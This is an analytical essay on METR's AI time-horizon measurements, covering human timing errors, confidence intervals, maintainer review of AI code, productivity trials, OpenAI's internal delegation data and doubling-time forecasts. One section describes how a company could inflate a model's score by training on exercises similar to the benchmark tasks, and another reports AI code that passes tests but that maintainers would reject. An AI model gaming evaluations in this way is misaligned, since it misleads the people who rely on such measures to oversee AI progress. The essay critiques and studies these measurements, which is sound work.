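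That figure is a useful correction to the idea that a model with a one-hour horizon can do half of all one-hour jobs. But it is an average over tasks of very different lengths, so it mixes the effects of messiness and length. It also describes the models of early 2025. METR's main reply is that the trend is similar in both halves. A reader who commented on Witkin's article added that the graph clearly contains some information, and that the useful question is how far it should change people's minds. The reader asked critics to specify where they expect the results to stop generalizing.

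Witkin also suspects that models had already seen some of the tasks. He identified 35 of the task families METR had used from HCAST, its main collection. Eleven have public solutions, and the tasks in another ten are public. If models remembered the answers, their results on those tasks would be weak evidence of how well they handle new work.

METR tested agents on problems from its own internal code, which could not have been in their training data. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix these problems as the METR engineers who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the engineers' times predicted. This is some reassurance that METR's results did not come from memorized answers, although the set of problems was small.

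### Code that passes the tests but not the review

An automatic test checks whether code gives the right results in certain cases. The maintainers of a software project, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves everything else working. A proposed change is called a pull request, and accepting it is called merging.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares whether AI-written code passes tests with whether it can be merged. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand and found that none could be merged as they were. The code often worked but had too few tests, the wrong formatting or generally poor quality. *METR Research Update*, the LessWrong version of the study,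 warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously because the study is so small.

In March 2026, METR (2026) published a larger study based on SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 solutions by five models to 95 of the problems. The models were released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR did not tell the maintainers which solutions came from an AI. It asked them to ignore missing tests, which made the review easier to pass than a real one.

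The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted 68% of them. METR treated that 68% as a perfect score, so if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's solutions, its adjusted score was 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests.

The gap in the level of success is similar however METR divides the data, but the gap in the rate of improvement is not. In this table, each number after ± is the standard error:

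| Comparison | Test score minus maintainers' score, in percentage points | Difference in yearly improvement, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 ± 2.7 | 9.6 ± 5.5 |
| Only models that were the best at release | 20.6 ± 3.0 | 4.1 ± 12.1 |
| The scikit-learn project | 18.3 ± 4.6 | −12.1 ± 10.0 |
| The Sphinx project | 23.3 ± 4.1 | 21.4 ± 7.6 |
| All five models, without the adjustment | 34.9 ± 2.2 | 15.5 ± 4.6 |

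A positive number in the last column means that test scores rose faster than maintainers' scores. In scikit-learn the maintainers' scores rose faster, though the error is almost as large as the difference. METR therefore sees only weak evidence that maintainers' scores improve more slowly.

A gap of this size can greatly shorten a time horizon. For example, if an agent has a 60-minute horizon and a slope of 0.6, and reviewers reject a quarter of the solutions that pass the tests, the agent has to pass the tests two thirds of the time for half its work to be accepted. It passes that often only on tasks of 27 minutes or less. If reviewers reject half of its passing solutions, however short the task, it would have to pass the tests every time and would have no 50% horizon.

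But the agents had only one attempt and got no feedback, while a person would normally revise the code after a review. METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. Newer models were already writing better code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, which the automatic tests do not measure.

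METR had also calculated time horizons from SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from real projects. These horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for METR's own tasks over a similar period, so tasks from real projects do not necessarily show slower progress. However, METR suspects that part of the difference comes from the estimates of how long the tasks take people. Those estimates assume an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code, and they may be too short for the easier tasks, which would exaggerate the difference in length between easy and hard tasks.

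### Developers working with AI

In July 2025 METR published a trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

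The slowdown surprised METR, partly because the best models of the time could solve 40 to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR later wrote that the gap between tests and maintainers' reviews makes the slowdown slightly less surprising. A developer who gets code that works but that maintainers would reject still has to read and repair it. The developers also knew their projects, so they needed much less time than the contractors whose hours define METR's horizons, and a model with a one-hour horizon could still slow them down.

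The 19% slowdown is out of date, though people still quote it. In its progress report for December 2025 to February 2026, METR wrote that newer models seem to speed developers up materially. It could not say by how much, because some developers refused to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study. They expected AI to speed up that work and did not want to do it without AI. The study therefore lost the tasks on which AI probably helped most, and METR thinks the true speedup is larger than the speedup in the raw data.

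Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once. If three agents each finish a two-hour task in parallel, the recorded time is two hours per task, but the developer has completed a task every 40 minutes on average. METR is now looking for other measures, such as automatic analysis of the records that coding agents leave.

The two studies suggest that the practical benefit of AI to programmers has grown since early 2025, which fits the rising time horizons. They don't show whether the benefit has grown as fast as the time horizons.

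### METR's tests of judgment

In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed (METR, 2026). On a separate research task without a single right answer, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

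When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Its supplementary tests included Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report; Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which tests conceptual reasoning; and a cheaper version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible.

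In the November update, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks. They also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score. The failures Newsroom America reported were in designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments, which both test judgment.

These findings are compatible. METR's staff found no useful evaluations among those the models produced, but that count would stay at zero, even as the evaluations improved, until one was good enough. A test like this can therefore show a weakness but not how fast it is shrinking. METR's staff are also demanding judges, because they design evaluations for a living. The result still matters for forecasts about AI research, where choosing what to measure is a large part of the job.

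Epoch AI avoided this problem by testing models on its own staff's work and giving partial credit. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) used tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held AI to the standard they expect of colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored best, with 65% on average. They met about two thirds of the scoring criteria, which does not mean that two thirds of the work was ready to use. AI had failed every task in an earlier attempt by Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI.

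### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that nobody designed as a test. In October 2026, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), a task counts as a success in these figures if the agent completes it without human intervention. The success rates are estimates, and OpenAI also groups the tasks by estimated human effort, whereas METR times people on most of its tasks.

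This is a strict standard for people who normally work alongside an agent. In OpenAI's September figures, a person had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026, and its earlier coverage of the company). The earlier coverage also points out that the September charts left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which would make agents look better if many of those tasks had failed. OpenAI changed its method for the November comparison, so the September and November figures do not form one series.

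The biggest problem is that researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, increasing the share of monitoring tasks from 20% to 50% would raise the overall success rate from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

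The bias could also go the other way. As agents improve, researchers may trust them with harder tasks of the same length, and the success rate would then understate the improvement. METR's fixed set of tasks avoids this problem but is artificial in a way that OpenAI's data are not, so each is a useful check on the other.

Agents that fail on most longer tasks can still be very valuable. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the typical respondent would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that agents are useful outside tests. In interviews, researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", or careless machine-made work. They said that people came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas discussed in the interviews, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped produce important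 insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Naam's comparison

Ramez Naam used these data to argue that the usual extrapolations of METR's chart are badly wrong. Naam compared two estimates of a model's 80% time horizon. The first uses the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to predict the horizon METR would find. The second is the model's horizon on real tasks inside OpenAI or Google. For the same model, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times the internal one at Google.

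Naam also compares the companies' results with the best AI available on 1 September 2026, for which the conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies that those figures are about 12 and nine minutes. Naam thinks AI's real abilities are impressive but far below these projections. He attributes the gap to the need for tasks that a machine can mark, which favours clear-cut problems over the messy ones found in real work.

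He responds to three objections in an addendum, including that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure. METR's November results suggest this objection is serious for the largest ratios. METR found horizons of up to 27 hours on its new tasks, but at a 50% success rate. Earlier models' 80% horizons were four to ten times shorter than their 50% horizons. If the same is true of the best public models, their 80% horizons would be about three to seven hours. That is still 14 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, but much less than 133 times.

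Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could explain part of the 133-fold gap, which compares OpenAI's results with the best AI from any company, but not the 33-fold gap, where the models are the same. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. These figures are inconclusive because "leading" means doing most of a task under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings.

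The third objection is that some real tasks are impossible. People have completed most of METR's tasks, so those tasks are possible, but a researcher may ask an agent for something that cannot be done. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would then be very short even if it were excellent at all the possible tasks.

Whose hours are counted may matter more than any of these differences. METR counts the hours a skilled newcomer would need. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, who know the code, then METR's internal test suggests that a newcomer might need five to 18 times as long. Twelve minutes for a researcher would become one to 3.6 hours for a newcomer, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to between two- and sevenfold. This correction is rough because METR's test covered only a few problems in one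 organization's code. But much of the gap could come from whose time is counted, rather than from agents being worse at real work.

Naam's other claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The last two rows of this table come from fitting a logistic curve through the two success rates for each month, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths in the two groups:

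| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months but faster than its original estimate of seven. The 80% horizon hardly grew, because the curve of success rate against task length became flatter as success on long tasks rose. The October 80% horizon is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios.

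Both horizons lie outside the range of the data, the 80% one far outside it, so a change in the tasks researchers delegated could easily have produced this pattern. The 50% result is a little more secure, because agents did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long.

The gap's effect on forecasts depends on whether it stays the same size. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so models would reach any given horizon on real work 18 months later than on the tests at METR's latest doubling rate, or three years later at its original rate. If reliable performance on real tasks is growing as slowly as the 80% row suggests, the delay will get longer every month.

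## How uncertain each model's figure is

METR publishes each model's time horizon with a 95% confidence interval. According to Kwa's January note for METR (2026), these intervals have usually run from about half to about twice the estimate. They are much wider for the best recent models, which also get the most attention.

### How METR calculates the intervals

METR's suite contains only some of the software tasks it could have used, and other tasks of the same lengths would have given a different horizon. To estimate how different, METR uses bootstrapping, a statistical technique that makes new samples by drawing at random from the original one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes three stages:

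1. Draw task families at random, putting each one back after drawing it, until there are as many as in the original suite. Some families come up several times and others not at all.
2. Within each chosen family, draw tasks in the same way.
3. For each chosen task, draw from the agent's runs in the same way.

METR then fits the logistic curve to the new sample and records the horizon. It repeats the whole procedure 10,000 times. The confidence interval is the range left after removing the lowest 2.5% and highest 2.5% of the results.

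The suite METR introduced in January 2026 has 79 task families. A random sample of 79 families, drawn with replacement, leaves out about 37% of them on average, so the interval mostly shows how much a horizon depends on which families happen to be in the suite. An agent's results within a family tend to be similar, so sampling tasks individually instead of by family would make the intervals too narrow.

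The calculation assumes that each task's human time is exact and that the logistic curve has the right shape. Either assumption could be wrong. When Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's curve with a more flexible one, their estimates for some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes fell outside METR's intervals. For the strongest models, the two curves were nearly the same.

### Why the intervals are widest for the best models

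METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, the one that alarmed so many people on social media, was 289 minutes. In METR's January 2026 comparison of its original suite (TH1) with the enlarged one (TH1.1), the interval for that estimate runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes. On TH1.1 the estimate rose to 320 minutes and the interval narrowed to between 170 and 729 minutes. The table converts these figures to hours and adds an older model and a newer one:

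| Model | Suite | Estimate | 95% interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | TH1 | 0.9 hours | 0.5 to 1.6 hours | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.1 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

The suite had many tasks both shorter and longer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, but very few that Claude Opus 4.6 usually failed. Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons imply a success rate of about 37% even on 30-hour tasks, the longest in the suite.

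Some of the 10,000 random samples will leave out several of the long tasks that Opus 4.6 failed. With so few failures on long tasks, the curve falls slowly and may not reach 50% until far beyond the longest task, so the interval can extend to 66 hours even though no task takes more than about 30. The lower end is much closer to the estimate because the suite has many more short and medium-length tasks.

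The curve for Opus 4.6 is also unusually flat, so small changes in its success rate change its horizon a lot. If it succeeded on 55% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, its horizon would be almost 17 hours.

METR narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5 by more than doubling the number of tasks in its suite that take people eight hours or more, from 14 to 31. But Opus 4.6 came out a few weeks later, in February, and its interval was as wide as the one for Opus 4.5 on the old suite, or slightly wider.

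### The March 2026 correction

METR first gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes. It lowered this to 11 hours 59 minutes after it found a mistake in its curve fitting. Alexander Barry, who wrote METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, explains that METR's program had been looking for the horizon h and slope b that made this quantity as large as possible:

C × L − b²

L measures how well the curve predicts the agent's successes and failures, and C is a constant that METR had set to 10. The b² term penalises steep curves, so every curve came out slightly flatter than the one that fits best.

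The penalty raised the horizons of strong models. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so the data mainly determine the left part of its curve, where success is high. A flatter curve then falls to 50% at a longer task length. Weak models had the opposite problem, so the penalty tended to lower their horizons. The mistake therefore slightly exaggerated both the latest result and the growth in horizons.

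On 3 March METR raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter. The change lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A correction of two and a half hours is small next to an interval that runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the old figure is well inside that interval.

### Whether one model is ahead of another

Most differences between neighbouring models on the chart are too small to support a ranking. In METR's January 2026 table, the horizons on the original suite are 114 minutes for Claude Opus 4.1, 122 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 138 minutes for GPT-5. The longest is 21% above the shortest, while the upper end of each model's interval is about four times the lower end.

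Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than these intervals suggest, because the models' errors are correlated. If the two-hour tasks in the suite are unusually easy for AI, every model looks better. But Kwa says the correlation makes the error in comparisons only "a bit smaller". METR also calculates each model's interval separately, so readers can't use the published intervals to work out how certain one model's lead over another is.

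One model's lead over another can disappear when METR changes its set-up. On the original suite, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes, 57% longer than the March 2023 version's 5.4 minutes. On TH1.1, their horizons are 3.6 and 3.5 minutes respectively.

One model's measured lead over another can also grow when neither model has changed. In January 2026 METR switched from Vivaria, its own software for running the tests, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. METR tested five models on the same tasks with both. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 30% longer than o3's with Vivaria but more than twice as long with Inspect. METR thinks o3 was somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, and some of the change is probably luck.

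Large differences between models' horizons are much more reliable than small ones. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on TH1.1 is 320 minutes, more than five times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and their confidence intervals do not overlap.

### Few long tasks, and the argument that the chart is easy to game

During 2025, the best models' horizons passed through the range from one to four hours. The original suite had only 14 tasks in that range, as shash42 pointed out in *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post on LessWrong.

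The post illustrates the problem with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model completed about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, but METR gave it a horizon of only 59 minutes. It had failed all six tasks of two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, and shash42 suspects that Anthropic had held back on cybersecurity training because those skills can be misused. If so, the model's horizon depended heavily on one topic.

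The data are even thinner for the longest tasks. METR has timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that take eight hours or more. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

shash42's main argument is that an AI company could easily raise its score. The research paper on HCAST, METR's main task collection, describes each task and lists them in order of length. A company could generate similar exercises or buy them from a supplier, then train its next model on them. It would not need to see METR's private tasks. Most of the tasks in the important range are about cybersecurity or machine learning, and OpenAI has openly said that it worked on those skills for its Codex models.

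Solving two more tasks could raise a model's time horizon by as much as the gap between Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. If the 14 tasks were spread evenly over the two doublings in task length between one and four hours, each would account for a seventh of a doubling. Solving one more would then raise the horizon by about 10%, and solving two more by about 22%.

shash42 doesn't accuse any company of doing this. Companies have good commercial reasons to train models for programming and machine learning, and the post argues that they may improve their scores without meaning to.

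The post also suggested that fitting a logistic curve produces a steady trend almost automatically. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that many other curves fit the results and give the same exponential growth. Another commenter added that a model stays on the trend only if it solves the extra tasks at the right time, which the curve does not affect. These are good replies about the trend, but they do not address the gaming of a single result.

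Kwa came closer to conceding the point a month later. Kwa wrote that any task a computer can score can also be used to train models, so METR can avoid overestimating real-world ability only if its tasks are more realistic than the ones companies train on, "which is hard".

In March, METR tested a cruder form of gaming, in which a model has already seen the tasks. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench research problems it then contained. Barry recalculated the horizons without the public tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

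Almost all of that fall came from RE-Bench. On four of its problems, Opus 4.5 succeeded in at most half of its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86%. When METR asked about this, Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR also ran simple checks of its own and found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also seems very good at this type of problem, which involves making something run faster or score higher. Barry suspects the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter.

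This is fairly good evidence against copying, but it can't rule out what shash42 described, because training on similar exercises would improve a model's results on both private and public tasks. The best protection would be a larger and more varied suite.

### How good the human timings are

METR typically had about four human attempts at each task, according to Nguyen and Fithian, and around half of the attempts at longer tasks failed. The length assigned to a task may therefore depend on how fast one or two people happened to work. For 29% of the tasks in TH1.1, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's judgment.

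Barry estimated the errors from tasks that several people had completed and from tasks with both a timing and an estimate. About 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four. If one person took two hours to complete a task, its true length could easily be anywhere from 40 minutes to six hours.

Many of these errors cancel out over the whole suite, but the tasks with the longest recorded times will include a disproportionate number whose lengths METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. To estimate this effect, Barry added more random errors to the task lengths and measured how the horizons changed. Barry then extended the pattern backwards to get a rough idea of what the horizons would be without any errors.

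The table compares the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Calculation | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| First announcement, February 2026 | 14 hours 30 minutes |
| After the March correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Corrected, and adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Corrected, using private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Corrected, using private tasks only and adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

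Every figure is inside METR's interval, although the last is right at the lower end. Barry warns against relying on the adjusted figures, since the true effect of the errors could be anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction. Still, the table suggests that if 12 hours was wrong, it was more likely too high than too low.

METR's treatment of failed attempts has the opposite effect. Suppose three people try a task. One finishes in 30 minutes, another in 60, and the third gives up after two hours. METR ignores the third attempt and records a length of 42 minutes, the geometric mean of the two successful times. But the third attempt is evidence that the task can take more than two hours. Counting it as exactly two hours would raise the length to 60 minutes.

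METR left out failed human attempts because it thought people often failed for reasons that don't apply to AI. To include them, it would also have needed many more attempts to work out how success depends on time.

METR fitted the same logistic curve to the same human attempts, treating people like AI agents. It was paying them to spend up to eight hours on a task, so it expected their 50% horizon to be about eight hours, but the curve gave about an hour and a half. Taken literally, this would mean that o3 had overtaken experienced engineers by April 2025.

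METR argues that the figure is artificially low because its pay scheme encouraged people to give up early. This is partly convincing, since few employers would expect professionals to fail half of all 90-minute jobs. But METR also lists insufficient expertise among the reasons for failure that do not apply to AI, which is harder to accept. If an experienced professional lacks the skills for a task, the recorded time describes only people better suited to it, and "a skilled person" means something narrower than most readers assume.

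METR's staff watched 50 recordings of people working on the tasks. In tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. The measured length of a short task therefore depends partly on how long its instructions are.

Witkin thinks METR timed too few people, and he doubts that the similar trends on other benchmarks make up for this. In a comment on Transformer, he points out that many of the human times for those benchmarks are guesses by the people who labelled the tasks. This weakens the evidence, but the errors aren't necessarily large enough to create a trend spanning several orders of magnitude.

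ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but the human times mattered more for the horizons themselves. Allowing for uncertainty in those times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, which would turn a 12-hour horizon into one of 15 to 18 hours.

### Why the trend is more certain than the horizons

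An error that affects all tasks in the same proportion doesn't change the doubling time. If every task were half as long as METR estimates, every horizon would be half as long. The line on the chart would move down but keep the same slope.

Such an error in a model's horizon also affects forecasts less than many people expect. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. A horizon of one working month is eight doublings away, or 4.8 years at one doubling every 218 days. If o1's true horizon were half as long, reaching a month would take one more doubling, or about seven months. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would take another 4.8 years.

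*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares AI with people directly. One participant in the discussion of it agreed that METR needs better human timings and that the horizons are sensitive to them. But a stronger human comparison moved the estimated date at which AI matches people only from early 2026 to late 2026.

Even an error that grows with task length would have little effect on the doubling time if it grew gradually. Kwa notes that the lengths of METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000, or roughly 13 doublings. Suppose METR is right about the length of the shortest tasks but overestimates the longest by a factor of two, with the error increasing steadily in between. The true growth over the whole range would then be about 12 doublings instead of 13, and the doubling time would be about 8% longer.

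An error confined to the estimated lengths of the long tasks would distort the recent part of the trend, a point Kwa credits to a colleague, Tom Cunningham. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon on TH1.1 grew from 60 to 320 minutes in nine months, doubling about every 3.7 months. If METR had overestimated the length of tasks near the top of that range by a factor of two, the true doubling time would be 6.4 months, and most of the apparent speed-up in 2025 would disappear. METR can't easily rule this out because it has timed people on so few of the longest tasks.

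ErnestScribbler describes a possible bias in the other direction. METR tries to match people to suitable tasks, so stronger engineers may have worked on the harder ones. They would have finished those tasks faster than the people who did the easier tasks would have, which would make the hard tasks look too short and progress look too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data and has asked METR for the information needed.

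Even with better timings, equal steps in human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for AI. For example, Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch in difficulty between two and 30 minutes, and they see no reason why tasks longer than 30 hours should follow the overall pattern of shorter ones. If difficulty barely rises over some range of longer tasks, a small improvement would let models complete tasks across that whole range, and the chart would show a sudden acceleration.

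## The changing doubling time and what happens when the line is extended

Different sources give the doubling time of METR's time horizons as seven months, four months or 3.6 months. All three numbers come from METR's results. They differ mostly because they cover different years, and partly because METR has changed its tasks twice.

### Where the three numbers come from

In January 2026 METR published doubling times for its original suite (TH1) and the enlarged one (TH1.1), each with three starting years. The yearly growth in the table is calculated from them:

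| Models released since | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Growth per year, TH1 | Growth per year, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6-fold | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10-fold | 17-fold |

METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on TH1.1, so the 2019 figure for that suite borrows their TH1 results.

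The seven-month doubling time is for the whole period since 2019. The estimate was 212 days in the first version of the paper and 196 days by the end of 2025. METR still rounds it to seven months, though 196 days is closer to six and a half.

The time horizon has doubled roughly every four months since 2023. *AGI Progress Journal*, a newsletter that tracks METR's estimates, reported that the doubling time since 2023 fell to 123 days when METR added Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. That figure is probably slightly too short, because METR's later correction in March lowered the horizons of recent models.

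The 3.6-month doubling time (about 110 days) comes from the November 2026 update, in which Kinniment and colleagues used both TH1.1 and the new suite, TH2. At this rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at seven months per doubling.

METR had already measured doubling times of 109 days on TH1 and 89 days on TH1.1 for models released since 2024, so most of the acceleration from seven months to 3.6 came in 2024 and 2025. The November figure suggests that it has lasted.

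### Faster progress or different tasks

The January table helps separate real acceleration from the effect of new tasks. The starting year affects the doubling time much more than the task suite does. On TH1 alone, the doubling time falls from 196 days to 109 when the trend starts in 2024 instead of 2019, so growth is about 1.8 times as fast. Switching from TH1 to TH1.1 with the same starting year, either 2023 or 2024, shortens the doubling time by only about a fifth.

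To make TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks that had passed its quality checks since the paper, removed 15 and revised others that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. These changes increased the measured growth rate by lowering the estimated horizons of older models and raising those of newer ones. The estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320. The gap between the same two models is therefore 5.7 doublings on TH1 and 6.5 on TH1.1.

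METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Its confidence interval for the TH1 doubling time since 2023 is 129 to 211 days, which just includes the new figure of 131 days. This is only limited reassurance, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and about two thirds of the tasks in TH1.1 came from TH1.

These changes barely show in the trend since 2019. The estimate for GPT-4 is lower and those for the newest models are higher, so the points curve upward more, but a single straight line through them has almost the same slope. METR found that the line fitted slightly less well than before.

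A change of suite can easily look like faster progress. *AGI Progress Journal* lists the drop in doubling time from 165 to 123 days as an update of 43 days. About 35 of those days came from the switch to TH1.1 in January, and about eight came from the later changes.

Comparing horizons from TH1.1 and TH2 can also make growth look too slow, because TH2's tasks are harder. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours on TH1.1 in February 2026, and the best public models reached up to 27 hours on TH2 in November, which suggests a doubling time of about eight months. But METR's own adjustments had put Opus 4.6 nearer five to eight hours. Faisal reports that most of TH2's human times are themselves estimates. If the estimates for the longest tasks are consistently too high, the 3.6-month doubling time is too short.

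Evidence from other tests suggests that much of the acceleration is real. The UK AI Security Institute found a doubling time of 4.7 months on its cybersecurity tasks from late 2024, after an earlier estimate of eight months at most. METR's November study of Anthropic used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which does not measure tasks in hours. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI.)

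That finding is about one company, and METR's time horizons do not clearly show a second acceleration. If the horizons had also begun to grow twice as fast in late 2025, they would now be doubling in less than two months. An average over several years could hide such a change.

### From one hour to one month

To extend the line, count the doublings between the current horizon and the target, then multiply by the doubling time:

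months needed = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour in February 2025. A working month is 167 hours, so the horizon would have to double about 7.4 times (log₂ 167) to reach that length. At seven months per doubling, this would take 52 months, until mid-2029. It would take about 27 months, until spring 2027, at 3.6 months per doubling.

Starting from the November 2026 result gives different dates:

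| Starting point | Doublings to 167 hours | At seven months per doubling | At 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour, February 2025 | 7.4 | Mid-2029 | Spring 2027 |
| 27 hours, November 2026 | 2.6 | Mid-2028 | September 2027 |

The two doubling times now give dates about nine months apart, compared with more than two years from the earlier starting point. So as the target gets closer, the choice of doubling time matters less and the accuracy of the starting figure matters more. If the true horizon in November was 13.5 hours rather than 27, each date moves later by one doubling time, to the end of 2027 and early 2029.

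Kwa's date for the same target on the long-run trend is 2030. This is later than mid-2029, probably because Kwa extended the fitted line, while the earlier calculation starts from a model that was somewhat above that line.

All these dates depend on three assumptions. One is that the tasks remain self-contained, mostly about software and checkable by a computer. METR's evaluation-design test involves a different kind of work, and progress on it is hard to express in hours. METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and by November Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", according to Faisal, but METR's staff could not use any of the results.

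Extending the line also assumes that the success rate stays at 50%. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was a little over one hour in February 2026. If that horizon also doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach a working month around spring 2028, at least six months after the 50% horizon does.

The last assumption is that the doubling time stays the same, which it has not done so far.

### METR's forecast and stronger versions of it

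METR's March 2025 announcement circulates with two timeframes for its prediction about software tasks that take people days or weeks. The version on METR's website has "in under a decade", while Kwa and colleagues' newsletter version has "in under five years". The trend supports both, since at seven months per doubling, a one-hour horizon in February 2025 would reach a 40-hour week in spring 2028. A decade leaves much more room for the trend to slow down, or for the results not to carry over to real software work.

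METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a report on a small forecasting study, also uses the longer period, for a harder goal. It suggests that agents may match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade if recent trends hold. Quoting "under five years" or "under a decade" therefore means little without the length and kind of task.

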